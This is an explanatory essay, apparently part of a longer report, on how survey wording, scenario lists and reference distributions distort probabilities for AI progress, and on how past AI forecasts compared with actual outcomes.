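A central bank can choose among inflation surveys, option prices and models built on decades of data. The equivalents for AI are all worse, and each would distort the weights differently.

**Expert surveys** are the most direct option because they can cover AI and its effects over decades. For example, the linear pool of the surveyed economists' growth forecasts could serve as a reference. But the pool goes out of date quickly when AI is advancing fast, and the survey's cap on extreme answers removed part of the upper tail that the scenarios are meant to account for.

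Growth is also a poor variable for telling AI scenarios apart if the experts think AI has little effect on it. If the growth distributions under slow and rapid progress are bell curves of equal width, the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 imply an EMR of about 0.43 between the two scenarios. Very different weights would then fit the reference almost equally well. Adding a variable that differs more between scenarios, such as labour force participation, would help. A survey can also ask for the scenarios' probabilities directly, as the economists' survey did, and fitted weights are then useful mainly as a check on the answers.

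**Prediction markets** let people bet on events such as an AI passing a specified test by a specified date. Prices for a series of dates give a distribution of arrival times and respond to news within minutes. But each bet is settled by the exact wording of its question, which may be a poor match for a scenario about the whole economy.

Long-dated markets are also unreliable for small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, but a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 3 cents. Someone who bets against it pays 97 cents for an expected 99 cents, a gain of about 2% over ten years. Unless the market pays interest on stakes, a savings account is usually better, so few people have a reason to correct the price. A market also can't properly price a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect the winnings.

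**Option prices** come from much larger markets. An option on a share index pays out if the index rises or falls past a certain level, so option prices at many levels imply a distribution for the index. But share prices reflect the profits of listed companies, which could soar while wages fell, and most options expire within a couple of years.

They also mix probabilities with investors' need for money. Suppose investors think an AI boom has a 15% chance, but value an extra dollar in a boom half as much as at other times because they would already be rich. The probability implied by prices is

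(0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 1) = 8%

If investors think a crash has a 10% chance and would value a dollar twice as much in one, the same calculation gives 18%. A reference distribution based on these prices would underweight the boom and overweight the crash, making the risks look more negative than investors believe they are. Brignone and colleagues give a similar warning about their distribution for interest rates. Taylor adds that market-implied interest rates have predicted actual rates very poorly over the past 20 years.

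**Past productivity growth** avoids these problems because it records what happened. It can show how much growth varies for reasons unrelated to AI, and any scenario should allow for that variation. But it leaves out anything without a precedent. If past five-year growth rates follow a bell curve centred on 2.5% with a standard deviation of one point, growth of 10% is 7.5 standard deviations away, and a scenario centred there will receive almost no weight. Adrian and colleagues stress that such a result can be due to a weakness in the reference rather than an implausible scenario. Anyone who thinks the reference understates extreme risks should supply one that gives them more weight.

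When policymakers disagree about the reference distribution, Adrian and colleagues advise reporting the weights under each candidate and treating the spread as a measure of robustness. For AI, the spread could be very wide. A rapid-progress scenario might receive almost no weight if the reference is past productivity growth, and a large weight if it is a survey of people who expect an economic transformation. Averaging the two weights would hide the disagreement about whether the past is a good guide to what AI will do, which is the disagreement a planner most needs to know about.

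## How wording and the list of scenarios change the probabilities

Experts can state probabilities directly, without anyone fitting scenarios to a reference distribution, but their answers depend on how a question describes the future and divides the possibilities. A well-known example comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports two forecasts from the survey for what sounds like the same event, with medians 69 years apart.

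### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

In all three surveys in the series, the forecast for when machines could do every occupation was much later than the forecast for when they could do every task, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). The forecast for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

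| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Nobody knows why the answers to the two questions differed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about an occupation that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

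Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Researchers also estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. People who cite the survey rarely mention that there are two dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one date, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

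### Fixing the year or the probability

Grace and colleagues tested a second difference in wording. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. The median answers are below.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for occupations) |
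|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Every occupation | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% |

For tasks, the typical respondent in the first group put the chance at 50% after 20 years, while the typical respondent in the second put it at 30%. After fitting curves to the answers and pooling them, the researchers got medians of 17 and 34 years. They weighted the two groups equally because they didn't know which wording was more accurate.

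The wording affects the skew as well as the date. Calculated from the middle column, quantile skewness is +0.33 for tasks and zero for occupations. A reader would conclude from the tasks row alone that researchers worried about a long delay, and from the occupations row alone that the risks were balanced.

AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, as Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That favours the wording with fixed probabilities, which gave earlier dates, but any method that produced early dates would have looked good over this period. In a 2008 experiment on other topics, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues found a slight advantage for the opposite method, fixing the values and asking people for the probabilities.

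### How a curve can create skew

Each respondent gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, so its curve can match any two of the points but usually not all three.

A gamma distribution always has a longer tail on the right. When its shape k is greater than 1, its mean is kθ and its mode is (k − 1)θ, where θ is the scale, so the mean always exceeds the mode by θ. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 30. The gamma curve that best fits these answers, by least squares on the probabilities, has a shape of about 6.3 and a scale of about 3.3 years.

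| | Respondent's answers | Fitted gamma curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10 years | 11.0 years |
| Median | 20 years | 19.5 years |
| 90th percentile | 30 years | 31.5 years |
| Quantile skewness | 0 | +0.17 |

The curve's mean is about three years later than its mode, although the answers were symmetric. A normal curve, which the economists' survey used for growth, would match all three answers and have no gap between mean and mode.

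Some of the real fits were much worse than this. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, nearly eliminating the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait. Such errors occur because squared error penalizes a change from 90% to 99.98% no more than a change from 50% to 60%, even though the first change multiplies the odds by several hundred.

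Adamczewski repeated the analysis with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled forecast hardly changed. The gamma curve is therefore a minor problem for the published medians, though it is a serious one for anyone measuring the skew of one person's forecast.

The pooling method matters far more. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year and combined the two questions about tasks and occupations. The skewness figures below use the 20th and 80th percentiles.

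| Pooled forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Quantile skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | +0.59 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | +0.85 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | +0.09 |

The date of 2843 comes from a minority who think full automation is centuries away or will never happen. The median doesn't depend on how late their dates are, so using it removes nearly all the skew. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, and neither method summarizes such divided answers well.

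### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and kept the different wordings because earlier answers had depended so much on them. Its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The dates forecast in the 2023 survey are now mainly of historical interest, since forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

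When a newer survey asked AI researchers about policy, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 35% of respondents had said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion has probably shifted, but the two figures don't measure by how much, because someone can support a slowdown without being optimistic about it.

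### What people forget when a list leaves it out

Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly using topics more familiar than AI. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of possible reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many failures out of 100 each one would account for.

People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems". It attributed only 14.0%, and spread most of the missing probability over the causes still shown. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

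A list of AI scenarios can mislead even if it includes a "something else" option. If the list omits a war or a ban on large training runs, respondents will probably assign too little probability to those possibilities and too much to the named scenarios.

The opposite happens when a researcher divides one possibility into several. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect, which they called unpacking. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In their notation, s(A) is the support a person finds for description A, and

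P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A unpacks into A1 and A2, then s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2). The parts together can therefore seem more likely than the whole.

In one test, Stanford students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death for a randomly chosen person in the United States. Students gave "natural causes" an average probability of 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

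Unpacking might explain part of the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Naming the last occupation to be automated draws attention to the ways full automation could fail to happen, which makes a late date seem more likely. Researchers could test this by asking about all occupations without the preceding questions.

### When a detailed story seems more likely

An event can't be less likely than a more specific version of itself. In 1982, at an international conference on forecasting, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters follow this rule. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone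 and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension.

The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine. A detailed story such as AI 2027 could raise the probabilities readers assign for the same reason, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

The 2023 survey shows a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Answers to the narrower question were higher, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

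Writing scenarios can also distort the writer's own probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan imagined in detail how those countries might develop, including whether Quebec would secede. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the possibilities, and the totals for mutually exclusive outcomes rose well above 100%. The effect was strongest in experts who drew on many different ideas, because they found it easier to see how each outcome might come about. People who write AI scenarios would do well to record their probabilities before they start writing.

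### The pull towards equal weights

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely. Their answer then depends on how many possibilities they consider, which small changes in wording can alter. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about the hottest day of the coming week. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

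About half of the participants gave the equal-weights answer, such as one in seven, when the wording suggested many possibilities, but only 19% did when it suggested two. The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, participants gave a job candidate a median chance of 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more.

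Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, following a plan they had registered in advance. They confirmed most of the effects on stated probabilities, though in weaker form. They found no consistent support for the original claim that the wording also changed which bets people took.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes that people start by giving each listed possibility equal weight, then adjust too little for what they know. The effect appeared in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. AI researchers are therefore probably less susceptible than the public, at least on questions about AI.

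Forecasts that assume a scenario are no safer. Fox, in *Partition-Edit-Count*, reports that the way a question groups events also changes people's conditional probabilities.

### Rapid AI as one scenario or two

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model a stated probability as a weighted average of several influences. A simplified version has only two, the forecaster's belief and equal weights:

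stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (number of listed scenarios in the group / total number of scenarios)

Here λ is the strength of the pull. Take the forecaster from the first section, who gives slow, moderate and rapid AI probabilities of 35%, 50% and 15% and expects growth of 2%, 3% and 10%. Suppose the pull is halfway, so λ = 0.5. If rapid AI is one scenario of three, its stated probability is

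0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 24.2%

If the survey instead lists two kinds of rapid AI, one led by a single company and one by several, the stated total is

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 32.5%

The last column shows what happens if the survey splits slow AI instead.

| | Belief | Three scenarios | Four, with rapid AI split | Four, with slow AI split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | 35% | 34.2% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
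| Moderate AI | 50% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Rapid AI | 15% | 24.2% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Mean growth | 3.70% | 4.35% | 4.98% | 3.98% |
| Mean–mode gap | +0.70 | +1.35 | +1.98 | +1.98 |

Splitting a scenario in two changes the results even when beliefs stay the same. Splitting rapid AI raises mean growth by about 0.6 percentage points, on top of the 0.65 points that the pull adds with three scenarios. It also makes the balance of probability positive, because rapid AI is now more likely than slow AI. Splitting slow AI lowers the mean but produces the same gap, because slow AI becomes the most likely outcome once a reader adds its two halves together.

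The pull toward equal probabilities raises the probability of any scenario that would otherwise get less than an equal share. In AI forecasts, that is usually the scenario with the most extreme growth, so the pull tends to exaggerate upward skew. Leaving extreme scenarios off the list can have the opposite effect.

Experts' answers are probably pulled less than halfway toward an equal share. The economists in the 2026 survey gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0%, less than half of an equal share. If they all had the same λ, it was at most 0.42, because a higher value would make their average belief in rapid progress negative. With a λ of 0.2, their average belief would have been about 9%, and the length of the list would have added the other five percentage points.

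### A dispute over where the list starts

A list also suggests which outcomes are normal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the economists' survey, had earlier given a panel of experts similar slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In November 2025 a critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as robots in some homes that can load a dishwasher. The critic wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which progress more or less stopped, and feared that without it respondents would expect more progress.

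One of the institute's researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so they could choose the slow one if they expected even slower progress. Some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened, and adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer. These points are reasonable, but only asking the question with different lists of scenarios could rule out an effect on the answers.

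The critic had more success with another complaint, made in a comment below *Introducing LEAP*. The panel had predicted what share of its members would choose each scenario, but the institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a respondent is certain that 45% of the panel will choose slow progress, 40% moderate and 15% rapid. The respondent would answer 15% for rapid progress while giving it no chance of being the most common choice. The institute corrected its wording within weeks, and the later survey avoided the problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

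### Remedies

A survey can avoid lists by asking for percentiles first. If someone gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, there are no scenarios to split. But this choice also has a large effect on the answers. In the 2023 survey, the group that received fixed probabilities gave much earlier dates than the group that received fixed years. The order of the questions matters too. Prava and colleagues include the influence of earlier answers in their model, so someone who has just given a high 90th percentile might also give rapid AI a higher probability.

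*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Both bounds depended on how the question divided the possibilities, so asking people for a range of probabilities does not solve the problem.

Varying the list is more promising, because it reveals the size of the bias. If a survey randomly shows some people three scenarios and others four, with rapid AI split in two, the simplified model predicts a difference of

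λ × (2/4 − 1/3) = λ/6

In the worked example, the stated probabilities differ by 8.3 percentage points, so λ is 0.5. Subtracting the equal-weights part and dividing by 1 − λ recovers the original belief of 15%. But this method requires many people. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, a survey needs about 50 people per list for an 80% chance of detecting a λ of 0.5, and about 320 per list for a λ of 0.2. The economists' survey had 69 participants in total.

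*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model to reduce the bias by asking the same person several questions. Suppose a forecaster separately judges whether growth will be below 2%, below 3% and below 4%. Each question has two answers, so the pull adds the same amount, λ/2, to each probability. Subtracting one probability from another removes that amount and leaves the relative likelihood of growth between 2% and 3% and between 3% and 4%. The method can't correct the top range, growth above 4%, because that range has no upper limit and so no second probability to use in the subtraction. This limits its use for AI forecasts, where the top range usually accounts for most of the skew.

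Forcing the probabilities to add up to 100% catches the kind of inflation that Tetlock observed, but it doesn't remove the effects of the list. Every column in the worked example adds up to 100%, and so did the answers about the car. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, scaling the averages to total 100% gives unnatural causes 36% when neither category is unpacked and 42% when both are. That difference is smaller than the original one, but it would be larger in a survey that unpacked only one category.

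In the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, less than an hour of training in probability made people's forecasts roughly 6–11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. The experiment measured overall accuracy, not sensitivity to the list of scenarios. Training is unlikely to remove that sensitivity, since Fox and Clemen found it even in leading decision analysts.

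Giving people examples of rare events can change their answers far more than any of these methods. In a 2023 study, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. If extinction counts as growth of −100%, the first answer lowers mean growth by about five percentage points and the second by almost nothing. The examples may help people express very small probabilities, or may lead them to think that a small answer is right. Grace and colleagues doubt that examples would change AI researchers' answers as much, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities.

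AI forecasters are easier to test because researchers can ask a language model the same question in many forms without it remembering the earlier ones. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues check whether a model's answers obey the rules of probability, including

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

If A and B are two kinds of rapid AI progress that can't both happen, the last term is zero, and a model fails the test if its probabilities for A and B add up to more than its probability for "A or B". The study measures each failure by the profit someone could make betting against the inconsistent answers. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The same check would work on people, as long as those who judged "A or B" were not the ones who judged A and B separately.

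## How past probabilities for AI progress turned out

Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so they have to be checked against what happened. An early check for AI came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025.

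### Faster AI, slower green technology

Four of the questions were about tests of AI. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

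| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than either group expected, but the experts had given the actual outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

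Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

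Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good average score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can judge the chance of unusually high outcomes, because a rule that ignores those outcomes also scores well.

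### Forecasts made since late 2024

Later forecasters already knew about some of these surprises. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the results.

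| Question | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
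| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. AI 2027, published a few months later, predicted faster AI progress than occurred, according to its authors' own grades.

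Most questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, are about later dates, but some early results are available. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published by the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment below the article points out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, so the jump looks less dramatic.

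The panel's forecasts were also too low, or nearly so, for the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

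### Tests for a skewed forecast

The simplest test is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Cotra's interim scores, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), form a small reliability table.

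| Stated probability | Tasks | Expected by the end of December | Achieved by 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 2 clearly, 1 probably |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The two clear successes were playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. The doubtful case was writing a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had proved enough new results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain them well enough without help.

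Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. But AI could still finish the year having completed exactly four easy tasks and one hard one, as the probabilities implied. Five tasks per row are also too few to show much. If 20% was the right probability for each hard task and the tasks were independent, AI would still complete three or more of them about 6% of the time.

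Scoring rules give each forecast a penalty. Two are in common use:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules, although some sites reverse the sign of the logarithmic score. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rules differ most when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The table shows the average penalties for an event with a true probability of 15%.

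| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.128 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.138 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.147 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.150 | 1.04 |

For an event that happened, lowering the stated probability from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the Brier score but raises the logarithmic score by about half. For the olympiad gold, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, so the two groups look almost equally wrong. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5, because the experts' probability was nearly four times as high. The logarithmic rule therefore exposes a thin tail better, but a forecaster's average penalty becomes infinite if even one event they called impossible happens.

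Either rule can miss an error about timing if the question has a single deadline. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Two people could agree on 60% but disagree about timing. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year would put the chance of success in the first five years at about a quarter, while someone who expects nothing before the mid-2030s would put it at almost zero. If success comes at any time before the deadline, both get the same Brier score, 0.16.

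The most informative test of a forecast of a quantity is the percentile at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes land above the 90th percentile, a tenth below the 10th, and half on each side of the median. If half land below the median but more than a tenth land above the 90th percentile, the upper tail of the forecasts was too thin. If fewer than half land below the median, the centre of the forecasts was too low.

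*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied this test to 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. Over all the questions, the percentiles were spread about as evenly as they should be, but this concealed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, a single skew for "AI progress" would have been wrong for both groups of questions.

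Prieto also found evidence that the forecasts' lower tails were too thin. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. An earlier analysis of the site, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found weak evidence that its users expected more AI progress than occurred. AI progress has therefore not consistently exceeded forecasts, even on one site.

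### Telling 15% from 5%

The forecaster in the first section could not tell whether growth had any upward skew without knowing whether the chance of rapid AI progress was 5% or 15%. Past forecasts could help if similar events given a 5% chance had happened 15% of the time, but detecting such an error takes many forecasting questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a series of independent events whose true chance is 15%. A checker rejects the 5% forecast only if the number of events that happen is so high that, if 5% were correct, at least that many would happen less than one time in 20.

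| Independent questions | Events needed to reject 5% | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18% |
| 20 | 4 | 35% |
| 40 | 5 | 74% |
| 52 | 6 | 81% |
| 100 | 10 | 94% |

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detection, which requires at least 52 questions. The tournament had only 38 resolved questions across all subjects, and only some were about AI.

When events are rare, most of the evidence comes from the few that happen. For example, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 26 independent results favouring the superforecasters by that much to cancel one 9 to 1 result for the experts.

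### One fast year, many surprises

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent. The same improvement in language models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading at once, so a single release can overturn dozens of forecasts. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) shows that people who answered after the announcement were generally more optimistic. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

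To see how much this matters, suppose one year in ten is a fast year for AI. In a fast year, each of ten surprising results has a 60% chance, and in other years each has a 10% chance. The overall probability of each surprise is

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 15%

A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten surprises a 15% chance. If the results were independent, five or more of the surprises would happen only 1% of the time. If fast years make all of them more likely at once, five or more happen 8.5% of the time. When that happens, the forecaster looks badly wrong on at least five questions because of one event, the fast year.

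Statisticians often express this as an effective number of questions:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, about 0.18 in this example. Ten questions about the same year are equivalent to only 3.9 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 5.4. No number of questions about that year would be equivalent to more than 5.7. A forecaster who answers ten a year would need about 14 years to reach the equivalent of 52 independent questions, assuming the years are independent of each other.

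Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having few results to check their forecasts against. Some of AI Digest's respondents also gave a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, 81% of their 684 ranges did contain it. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because the ranges covered only five results and Epoch AI notes that performance on the benchmarks is correlated. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

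Dependence between the tournament's four AI results also changes how strongly they favour the experts over the superforecasters. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' about 1 in 500, or 65 times as high. But the probability that several events all happen can be as high as the probability of the least likely one. At that limit, the superforecasters' probability would have been 2.3% and the experts' 8.6%, less than 4 times as high. The true ratio can't be calculated because nobody asked the forecasters for joint probabilities.

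### Were the upper tails too thin?

Forecasters may have given too little probability to fast progress, or their forecasts may have been reasonable and AI happened to progress unusually fast for a few years. The second explanation is plausible for the experts in the 2022 tournament. If the probabilities in the first table are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, the four outcomes fell at about the 79th, 75th, 57th and 91st percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and one period of fast progress could easily produce four results like that.

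Luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' errors. The four outcomes fell at about the 91st, 93rd, 80th and 98th percentiles of their forecasts. However the questions were related, those forecasts gave at most a 2.3% chance of all four results being this high. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI progress, not just unlucky.

The panel's more recent misses support the same conclusion, since its members made their forecasts after years of surprises. But the timing of results biases this evidence. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 15 arrive by the end of 2026. All 15 resolved questions have resolved "yes", so the forecaster seems far too cautious, but the other 85 milestones may not arrive by 2030. The panel's results on programming problems and task length were known before their deadlines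 because progress was fast. If progress had been slow, nobody could have confirmed a miss yet.

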